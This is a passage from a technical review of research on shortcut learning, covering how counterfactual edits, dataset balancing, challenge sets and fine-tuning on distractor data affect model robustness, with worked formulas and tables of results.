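- The cross term, r·r₁/(1 + a), averages 2a/(1 + a), because r·r₁ averages a(1 + a) + a(1 − a) = 2a.

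Adding the first two and subtracting the cross term gives:

error with partial edits = 1/2 − a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) ÷ (2(1 + a))

This equals 1/6 when a = 1/2. The published proof gives the cross term as a instead of 2a/(1 + a), because it assumes that the product of r₁ and r₂ averages zero. The noise in the two scores is independent, but both scores depend on the label, so the product averages a(1 − a).

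The correction makes the result less pessimistic. Without edits, the error is 0.167. If editors change features that carry 60% of the intended evidence, the published formula gives an error of 0.275, but the correct value is 0.125. Joshi and He's main point still holds, because edits that cover less than half the evidence increase the error on this test.

The same model can be used to calculate accuracy, which Joshi and He do not do. If a classifier answers according to the sign of its score, its accuracy depends on the score's average divided by the score's standard deviation. The table gives the results for three kinds of test.

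| Training data | Shortcut works as in training | Shortcut is uninformative | Shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Originals and complete edits | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Originals and edits covering three quarters of the evidence | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Originals and edits covering half | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Originals and edits covering a quarter | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
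| Complete edits only | 50.0% | 76.0% | 92.1% |

In the middle column, edits covering half the evidence give the same accuracy as no edits, which independently confirms the threshold. The other columns show how much the result depends on the test data. On ordinary data, even complete edits lower accuracy, while on a challenge set that reverses the shortcut, even edits covering a quarter of the evidence look like a large improvement.

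The bottom row is the most relevant to challenge sets. A model trained only on the edited copies scores 92.1% when the shortcut is reversed, better than the robust model, but does no better than guessing on ordinary data. When the shortcut is uninformative, it scores the same as the uncorrected model. It relies on the shortcut as strongly as the uncorrected model does, but in the opposite direction.

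All these figures are for a linear model trained from scratch on unlimited data. Fine-tuning normally starts from a pretrained language model, and a few hundred examples may not stop it from using a useful feature that the editors left unchanged. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the effects better than their size.

### Should any single feature predict the label?

The mixing example balances one known cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter standard for tasks that require understanding language, which is that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should give any information about the label. With two labels, each word should appear equally often with both.

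Their standard applies even to words with an obvious connection to the answer. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would look at the context. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word is sensible if the aim is only to classify reviews, but they object that a high score is then weak evidence that the model understands how language expresses sentiment.

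They also show how easily human choices violate the standard. Suppose someone collecting reviews rejects negative ones that contain "amazing" with probability r (a different quantity from the score above). Among the reviews with that word, the share labelled positive becomes:

share positive = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the share is 67% no matter how many reviews the person collects. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. At a threshold of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times is detectable if it predicts the label 60% of the time, and a word that occurs 10,000 times is detectable at 51%.

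Gardner and colleagues derived a rule for removing such correlations by editing examples. If edits to different features are independent, the practical solution is to flip the label about half the time. In their comparison of two edited datasets, edits to yes/no questions flipped the label at a median per-word rate of 43%, and almost all the words lost their detectable correlation with the answer. Edits to film reviews always flipped the label, and the correlations remained about as common as before. They treat the rule as a guideline because human edits are not independent.

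This differs from the theory of counterfactual pairs, in which every edit flips the label, because Gardner and colleagues looked at the edited examples on their own. Suppose an unedited word predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. If every edit flips the label, the word predicts correctly in 10% of the edited copies and 50% of the originals and copies combined. If half the edits flip the label, it predicts correctly in 50% of the copies but 70% of the combined data. The best way to edit therefore depends on whether the originals stay in the training set.

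Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing every word would be too little to remove all shortcuts. Their example is a training set of four reviews:

- "very good" is positive;
- "very bad" is negative;
- "not good" is negative;
- "not bad" is positive.

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. A model can still memorize pairs of words, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". Balancing pairs would leave the same problem with groups of three, and so on. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn, because neither the whole text nor any part of it would predict the label.

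Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People usually like receiving gifts, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Balancing a dataset to remove that correlation would also remove a piece of common sense. They make an exception for social stereotypes, and they accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalization.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two things. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the label. If reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" predicts nothing by itself, but adding or removing it changes the meaning.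 Word counts cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to supply knowledge about the task.

The pizza case may be atypical. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features researchers call spurious in language tasks do affect the label, and that these are more common than features that don't. Training a model to completely ignore features that affect the label would be a mistake.

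Schwartz and Stanovsky's objections are strong against balancing everything but much weaker against balancing a particular cue like "pizza". They also count for less when the dataset is a test, because removing every single-word cue makes a high score more meaningful and takes no knowledge from the model. Removing those cues from training data can take away common sense that the model has no other way to learn. Gardner and colleagues hint at this difference when they write that such data is needed to evaluate systems "and (presumably) to train them".

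### Conditions under which correction provably works

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) proves that balancing a known cue against the label works under two conditions. First, among examples with the same label, the intended part of the input must be unrelated to the cue. Second, in the balanced data, the intended part must contain everything the input reveals about the label. The best model on the balanced data then keeps the same accuracy however the correlation between cue and label changes, and no other model does better across those changes.

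They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from digits above it, and red or blue noise at the top of each image served as the cue. All the scores below come from test images in which the cues were unrelated to the label.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
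| Balanced, but a green cross also predicts the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the color depends on both the cue and the label | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when the conditions held. It failed when a second cue remained, because the intended part no longer contained all the information about the label. It also failed when the cue and the label jointly determined the color, which remained unbalanced even though the cue was balanced.

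Schrouff and colleagues found another kind of failure with Amazon reviews, where the text determines the label (whether readers find the review helpful). They compared a model trained on data that balanced the cue as well as the labels with one trained on data that balanced only the labels. On reviews in which the cue was unrelated to the label, balancing the cue raised accuracy in the worst group from 9% to 40%, but overall accuracy was only 58%. The other model had reached 66% on data like its own training data, where the cue could help it. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing might not produce the best possible model for this kind of task.

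*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies augmentation, the addition of altered copies of the training examples. The copies change the shortcut and keep the label, the opposite of a counterfactual pair. The main case is predicting a patient's condition from clinical notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a model may use a caregiver's writing style as a shortcut. To counter this, a language model rewrites each note as every other caregiver would have written it.

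With perfect rewrites, style carries no information about the condition. Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier on such data also has the best possible worst-case accuracy across all possible correlations between caregiver and condition. The proof assumes that the notes contain all the relevant evidence in a form that does not depend on style.

Real rewrites are imperfect, so they also derived an upper limit on the error. It is the sum of four things:

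- the model's error on the augmented training data;
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of original notes grows;
- the average distance between the generated notes and the notes each caregiver would really have written;
- a term that disappears as the generated notes become accurate.

Estimating what another caregiver would have written requires further assumptions. Among patients with the same medications, test results and other recorded data, which caregiver a patient saw must be unrelated to what each caregiver would write. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of seeing every caregiver. If one caregiver mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records it, a poorly designed rewriting program might treat those readings as part of the caregiver's style and add made-up readings to other patients' notes.

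In a smaller experiment with restaurant reviews, extra data helped only when it broke the misleading correlation in the training data. Feder and colleagues selected the training reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. When that correlation changed, ordinary training reached 64% accuracy, and reweighting the same reviews reached 68%. Asking a language model for more examples without further guidance lowered accuracy to 62%, while adding rewrites based on matched reviews raised it to 75%.

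### Predictions for experiments

If these models are right, fine-tuning on a narrow challenge set should often reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. The fine-tuned model's score would rise sharply on that set and fall on ordinary data, as in the bottom row of the accuracy table. Its score would improve little or not at all on a test in which the cue is uninformative.

A narrow set could also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose Joshi and He's model has two equally useful shortcuts, and new training examples balance only one of them. The weight on the other rises from 1/4 to 1/3. When the balanced shortcut points to the right label and the other points to the wrong one, accuracy falls from 72% to 50%. Counterfactual pairs should be less prone to this, because the label flips while every feature the editors leave unchanged stays the same, which breaks the link between the label and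 those features, including shortcuts nobody has noticed.

The same mechanism implies that, among datasets of equal size, those whose edits change many kinds of intended features should produce more robust models than those that repeat one kind. More examples of the same edit should help much less, since they add no evidence about the features that the edits don't change. Joshi and He tested the first prediction on real text.

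Adding ordinary examples to a set of counterexamples should restore accuracy on ordinary data and stop the model from learning the reversed cue. The best training set will not always make the cue exactly uninformative, as Chou and Hoang found with their larger network, but it should seldom consist of counterexamples alone.

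## Experiments that fine-tune on challenge sets

Researchers began retraining models on challenge sets before most of this theory existed. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced misleading sentences such as the one about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl. The paper's program changes a few words of a question, invents a wrong answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement. It turns a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then correct the grammar, and the sentence goes at the end of the passage.

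These sentences make a good test. Jia and Liang scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Sixteen models' average score fell from 75.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions to 36.4 when the misleading sentences were added. In an easier version with one misleading sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016, lost about 30.

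To find out whether the misleading sentences could also train a better model, Jia and Liang trained one copy of BiDAF on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus a machine-written misleading sentence for each training question. Then they changed the test by moving the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and using new fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean.

| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and misleading sentences |
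|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Misleading sentence at the start, with new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The extra training raised the model's score by 35.6 points on the original adversarial test but by only 4.9 on the modified version. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

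In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) measured how much a model's score fell when the misleading sentence moved and when its fake answers also changed. They used a stronger model, and 20% of its training examples contained a misleading sentence. When that sentence always came at the end in training, the model scored 79.6 on test examples that also had it at the end. The score fell to 52.0 when the sentence moved to the start, and to 46.9 when the fake answers changed as well, so most of the loss came from position. A model trained with the sentence always at the start scored 79.8 when it was at the start and 60.2 when it was at the end.

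To fix this, they inserted the sentence at a random place and drew the fake answers from all SQuAD answers of the same type. The model then scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on every version of the test, and its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell only from 84.7 to 83.5. Even always putting the sentence in the middle in training worked fairly well, with scores of 74.7 when the sentence came at the end in the test and 74.3 when it came at the start. This is probably because a rule like "skip the middle sentence" is harder to learn than "skip the last sentence".

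The model's numerical representations of words also limited its performance, because they did not distinguish antonyms well and many of the misleading sentences replace a word with its antonym. Wang and Bansal added an input that marks when a word's synonym or antonym appears in the other text. Without misleading sentences in training, this raised the score only from 42.5 to 44.6. With them, it raised the score from 77.0 to 78.9 and removed nearly all of the loss on ordinary questions. The corrective examples trained the model to use the new input, which ordinary SQuAD questions had not done.

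### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

HANS also covers two narrower forms of the basic overlap shortcut. A model may answer yes when the words of the second sentence appear in the first as an unbroken sequence, or when they form a complete clause there. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not imply it. Each of the three forms has ten sentence patterns, five for each answer.

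McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs with the 30 HANS patterns to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four of their models. The models then generally did very well on HANS, but the one that ignores word order still failed where word order determines the answer. Accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.3 points for BERT and for one other model, but fell by 3.1 and 6.4 points for the remaining two.

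A model could score this well by memorizing the 30 patterns, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, withholding six patterns each time and testing on those six. Each pattern was withheld once. The averages below are for BERT, calculated from their published results.

| Withheld patterns | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and the other HANS patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is no | 12% | 56% |
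| Correct answer is yes | 98% | 73% |
| All | 55% | 64% |

The training raised BERT's accuracy by 44 points on pairs where overlap misleads, but by only 9 points overall, because the model now often answered no when the right answer was yes. A test with only misleading pairs would have made the training look far more successful than it was.

Passive sentences show how this happened. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies that the tourists supported the authors, and BERT trained on MNLI alone correctly answered yes to every pair of this kind. After training on HANS patterns that included passives only with the answer no, it got all of these pairs wrong. When the added passives all had the answer yes, it answered yes to every passive that needed a no. In both cases BERT had apparently learned to link passives with one answer, which is a small-scale version of the reversed cue.

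Other patterns did transfer. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators") rose from 0% to 100%. BERT also learned that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not imply that the artists saw the authors, with accuracy rising from 8% to 84%. A bias toward answering no cannot explain that result, because BERT still got 96% right on the withheld adverb pairs where the answer is yes.

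McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on other researchers' dataset, which uses comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and mostly different vocabulary from HANS. Training on all the HANS patterns improved BERT's accuracy greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. HANS contains no comparisons, so these gains are better evidence than any HANS score that BERT relied less on word overlap after the training.

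### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used retraining to find out why a challenge set is difficult. They called the method "inoculation by fine-tuning", because the model receives a small dose of what harms it. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data and score it on both the original test and the challenge test. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when its score on the original validation data has not improved for five passes.
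3. Score it on both tests again.

They distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and the original score stays high. The model could handle these examples all along, and the original training data had too few of them.
- Neither score changes much. The model itself has a weakness that a few examples cannot repair.
- The original score falls, whatever happens on the challenge test. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels have different proportions or one of them has its own shortcuts.

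Fine-tuning on six challenge sets produced three different outcomes. One set adds "and true is true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs, which reduces word overlap without changing the meaning. After training on 100 such examples, fewer than 0.03% of the number in MNLI, a standard model had closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on MNLI and on the challenge set. The gap remained for a set with spelling errors, even when the model could read individual letters. On a set about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the model's MNLI score fell substantially. In that set, 95% of the pairs with "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence have the label "neutral", so the model could learn the label from the phrase.

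The method is better at exposing a dataset's weaknesses than at measuring its value for training. A model that learns to ignore the words "and true is true" will close the gap between its scores on the original and challenge test sets, but it may rely on word overlap as much as before, since the added phrase never varies. Showing that it relies on overlap less would require a different test of the same shortcut, such as HANS. If the gap remains, the reason may simply be that the model was fine-tuned on too few challenge examples.

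*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* applies the method to Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. A small model trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 86.3 on SQuAD and 71.0 on the challenge set. After fine-tuning on 700 random challenge examples, it scored 84.2 and 81.3, which narrowed the gap from 15.3 points to 2.9. Of that 12.4-point reduction, 10.3 points came from a better score on the challenge set and 2.1 from a worse one on SQuAD. The loss on SQuAD was larger when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 such examples, which closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered the SQuAD score by 7%.

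The paper's main idea is to choose the challenge examples more carefully. Only 728 of the set's 1,787 questions come with a misleading sentence, so a random sample contains many ordinary questions. One alternative is to use only questions with misleading sentences. Another is to use the most ambiguous examples, those on which the model's score varied most over five passes of training. The paper also tests the models on TriviaQA and on a copy of the challenge set with the sentences of each passage shuffled.

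| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Challenge set | Shuffled challenge set | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with misleading sentences | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples produced the best scores on both versions of the challenge set, even though there were fewer of them. With random examples, less than half of the gain remained after shuffling (4.9 of 10.3 points), which again suggests that the model had partly learned to skip the last sentence. With ambiguous examples, 7.0 of 12.4 points remained.

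But all three methods lowered the scores on SQuAD and TriviaQA. In the paper's own results, random examples lowered both scores less than ambiguous examples did, although the paper presents the ambiguous ones as the least damaging choice. The paper also does not describe keeping the fine-tuning examples out of the challenge test. If the two overlap, some of the gains come from memorization, including those on the shuffled copy, which has the same questions.

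### A training set with many shortcuts

Each of these sets targets one or a few shortcuts. SpuriVerse, an image set built by Yang and colleagues, covers 124 shortcuts that are much more varied. They include judging from ski poles that a walking person is skiing, and mistaking a mannequin for a real person.

The set is useful for diagnosis because of how the researchers selected its cases. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its 11,225 wrong answers to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed with 194 of those attributions. For each of these 194 cases, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This comparison provides direct evidence that the cue causes errors, which a low score alone could not.

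The gain described earlier, from fine-tuning on generated images, was the largest. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original images raised its accuracy on held-out shortcuts only to 45.6%. There were about 870 generated images and 87 originals, so the difference may be mostly due to quantity. The researchers also fine-tuned on a mix of the generated images and ordinary questions. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to no fine-tuning.

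| Fine-tuning data | Held-out shortcuts: Llama | Held-out shortcuts: Qwen | Ordinary questions: Llama | Ordinary questions: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | +17.6 | +10.4 | −7.0 | +0.2 |
| Generated images | +38.4 | +43.2 | −16.6 | −14.0 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | +29.6 | +29.6 | −8.7 | −6.7 |

Adding ordinary questions roughly halved the loss in accuracy on such questions and preserved about 70 to 75% of the gain. This partial protection fits the prediction that ordinary examples help preserve ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the training set the same size and varied the share of misleading images from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, both models improved on held-out shortcuts and got worse on ordinary questions. The best mixture therefore depends on how often misleading cues occur in actual use.

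The June 2025 preprint gives the best unmodified model's score as 37.1% in its summary and 37.9% in its table, while Yang and colleagues give 35.0% in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. They remeasured the unmodified models for that version and added error margins, but left the fine-tuning results unchanged. The new measurements affect how far to trust the gains from fine-tuning. Llama's score on the 124 original images fell from 37.9% to 25.3%, while Qwen's hardly moved (33.9% to 35.0%), so Qwen's starting point is more reliable.

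### Could distrust of obvious cues explain the gain?

The models fine-tuned on generated images scored 78% and 80% on SpuriVerse, but a model could come close to those scores just by rejecting the wrong answer that the cue suggests and guessing among the others. Random guessing gets 40.7% of the questions right, which is what one would expect if about 63% of them had two options and the rest had four. With that mix, a model using this strategy would always be right with two options and right a third of the time with four, or about 75% overall.

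The models cannot have always rejected the obvious answer, because a model that did would score far below the 57% and 67% they reached on ordinary questions. If they rejected it at all, they did so only for some images, such as those that one object dominates. The published scores are compatible with such a habit, with a real improvement in attention to the image, or with both.

Testing a model on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer could show whether it has learned the task or only learned to reject the shortcut's answer. A model that has learned the task will be right whether or not the shortcut is, while one that has only learned to reject the shortcut's answer will get these examples wrong. The withheld HANS patterns included such examples, and the newly trained model lost accuracy on them.

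Yang and colleagues also prompted the models to describe possible misleading cues and then answer without relying on them. Without any training, this raised accuracy on the original images from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two points. The models could therefore already avoid some of these cues, and fine-tuning may in part have made them do so by default.

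### Irrelevant information in reasoning problems

More recent challenge sets add distracting sentences, much as Jia and Liang did, to problems that take several steps of reasoning. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. In one problem, a campus has three supermarkets of one kind, a science park has one more than that of another kind, and the task is to find how many the park has. The problem also includes numbers for other places, which the solution does not need. A model that tries to use every number it sees will go wrong, although that approach usually works on textbook problems.

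GSM-DC can generate problems with any number of distractors and solutions of any length, so it can precisely measure how susceptible a model is to distractors. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one distractor and 2% of the time with fifteen.

The training experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 30,000 problems with solutions of up to 15 steps. The versions of the training set differed in how many distractors the problems contained. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

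| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps | Test without distractors, 16 to 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| A moderate number | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| A mixture of levels | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

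Training with many distractors gave the best results on every test. On the shorter problems, it cut the relative drop from 56% to 5% and did not reduce performance on problems without distractors. Training with few distractors also made the drop small, but the resulting model did much worse on problems without distractors than the model trained with none. It is unclear why a few distractors would do more harm than none or many. One possible explanation is chance differences between training runs.

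The paper's out-of-distribution test uses longer problems, which have more steps but the same kind of distractors as the training problems. The gain on these longer problems is only about 5 points, because the model can hardly solve problems of this length even without distractors. The experiment did not test other kinds of irrelevant information, such as a wrong calculation or a misleading opinion.

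Yang, Huang and colleagues also trained a second model to score each step of a solution, using faulty solutions with irrelevant numbers or arithmetic errors inserted. Using its scores to choose among several candidate steps raised the share of longer problems solved from 18.6% to 24.2%. Challenge data can therefore help train a checker as well as retrain the model that makes the mistakes.

### The same data with different training methods

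*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces separate datasets for testing and training. The test set, NoisyBench, adds irrelevant material to eleven existing benchmarks on topics such as reasoning, document search, tool use and social bias. The material is a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The training set, NoisyInstruct, uses the same three kinds of material but takes its questions and documents from other sources.

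The researchers trained three open models on NoisyInstruct in three ways. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward when another model judges them correct. The third method adds a reward for picking out the useful information before answering. The table shows the average score over the eleven benchmarks with hard negatives, calculated from the published results.

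| Model | No extra training | Supervised | Reinforcement, reward for answer | Reinforcement, reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

These are ordinary averages, whereas Lee and colleagues report harmonic means, which a single very low score can dominate. For the DeepSeek model, a score of 0.8% on one tool-use benchmark pulls the harmonic mean down to 6.3, so the later improvement looks like a fourfold increase. They also report a harmonic mean of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B's scores with random documents after the evidence reward, but the correct value is 44.7.

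Supervised training on NoisyInstruct made both Qwen models much worse, while reinforcement learning on the same dataset made them better. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to forgetting, in which imitating the training examples overwrote abilities the models already had. The value of a dataset for training therefore depends partly on the training method, and a failure with supervised fine-tuning doesn't show that the examples are useless.

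The largest model gained only 2.4 points, even with the evidence reward. That reward also requires knowing which information is useful, and most challenge sets do not record this. The comparison has no control model trained with the same reinforcement learning on questions without irrelevant material, so some of Qwen3-4B's improvement on a mathematics competition, from 14.4% to 25.5%, could come from more practice at reasoning.

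### Narrow and broad sets compared

The table below groups the main results by the four test distances. Each figure is the change in points from the model without corrective training, and a dash means the comparison has no such test or no comparable figure.

| Corrective data | Same set | New examples of the same shortcut | Held-out shortcuts | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentences at the end (Jia and Liang) | +35.6 | +4.9 | – | −0.7 |
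| Misleading sentences in random places (Wang and Bansal) | +34.5 to +36.0 | – | – | −1.2 |
| HANS patterns, BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | – | +9 | – | +0.3 |
| Many distractors in arithmetic (Yang, Huang and colleagues) | +42.0 | +5.4 | – | +0.4 |
| NoisyInstruct with evidence reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B (Lee and colleagues) | – | +2.4 | – | – |
| 124 image shortcuts, Qwen (Yang and colleagues) | – | – | +43.2 | −14.0 |

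Fine-tuning on the narrow sets produced large gains on the same kind of examples but much smaller gains on slightly different ones. Wang and Bansal's random placement also fixed the failure on moved sentences, but its training data included moved sentences. Their result shows that a broader set can protect against more variations, but not whether it helps with variations it doesn't include.

Only the image experiment tested models on shortcuts held out of training. It had by far the most varied training data and by far the largest drop in performance on ordinary questions. BERT and the small arithmetic model had no such drop, so corrective training does not always cause one. Those two trained either on a mix that included ordinary examples or on problems that closely resembled them, whereas the image models trained only on questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

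The experiment does not establish that variety caused the transfer. Yang and colleagues reduced the share of misleading images by removing whole shortcuts, so the number of shortcuts and the number of images fell together. A direct test would keep the number of misleading images roughly equal, comparing models trained on ten images of each of 87 shortcuts with models trained on about a hundred images of each of nine. If variety matters, the models trained on 87 shortcuts should do better on held-out shortcuts.

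## Experiments with text edited to flip the label

Most challenge sets target a known shortcut, whereas counterfactual pairs should in theory also work against shortcuts nobody has noticed. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) tested this on two tasks by paying crowd workers to edit existing examples.

Workers were asked to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, keep them coherent and change nothing else. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The phrase "sports movie" now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

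The inference examples came from SNLI, a dataset much like MNLI. Every first sentence in SNLI describes a scene, and the second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For the first sentence "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the second from "Students are indoors", which follows, to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts it. Workers made four edited versions of every pair, two with a new first sentence and two with a new second sentence, so that each kind of edit covered both of the other labels. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

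The project cost $10,778, at 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check. The training data contained 1,707 film reviews with one edited copy each, and about 1,670 inference pairs with four edited copies each.

### The original claim

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on the film reviews. The table shows the accuracy of two of them, BERT and a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies.

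| Training data | Linear: original reviews | Linear: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited copies | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier behaved much as the simple theory predicts. It scored high on edited reviews but poorly on originals when trained on edited copies alone, and well on both when trained on both. BERT showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which the shortcuts did not hold.

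The last two rows compare training sets of equal size. Replacing half the originals with edited copies lowered each model's score on original reviews by less than 2 points. On edited reviews, it raised the linear classifier's score by 33 points and BERT's by 9. When the linear classifier was trained on originals alone, its weights linked "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. These associations disappeared when it was trained on both originals and edited copies.

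A model could score better on edited reviews just because it was trained on edited reviews, so the results on other sources matter more. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, none of which their workers had edited. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model trained on originals and edited copies beat the control, which was trained on 3,400 originals. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter. For sentiment, then, the edits were useful as training data even when compared with a proper control.

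The inference results were less complete, because Kaushik and colleagues tested these models only on SNLI pairs and edited versions of them. On pairs whose first sentence had been edited, BERT got 44.6% right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 64.6% after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs. The same second sentence occurs with different labels in this test, so a model that ignores the first sentence can do little better than chance. The gain is therefore good evidence that BERT relied more on the first sentence, at least in text written by these workers. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell 4.3 points, from 77.8% to 73.5%.

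### Contrast sets, which are only for testing

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended the same kind of editing for a different purpose, to evaluate models. For each of ten datasets, researchers, usually the dataset's creators, made small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. An original and its edited versions make up a contrast set. A model is "consistent" on the set only if it answers every example correctly.

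One dataset tests parsing, which means identifying which words belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". A parser that relies only on the words "demanded talks with" gives the same analysis both times, so it must get one sentence wrong. The tested parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs, although it scores 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark.

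Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and lost 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not much harder for people. Writing an edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, so a test of a thousand examples took about a week of work.

Gardner and colleagues provided no matching contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new simple rules from them. They also acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Nobody can write every possible edit of an example, so a model that passes may still fail on a missing one.

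That limitation matters far less in a test set than in training data. If every editor changes a verb, the set can still be used to identify models that ignore verbs. But training on it would teach a model to ignore everything else, as in Joshi and He's example of the children eating pizza.

### The comparison with ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, supplied the test on another dataset that the inference experiment had lacked. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

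- the 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times to check that the result did not depend on the sample;
- the 1,700 original pairs without their edited copies.

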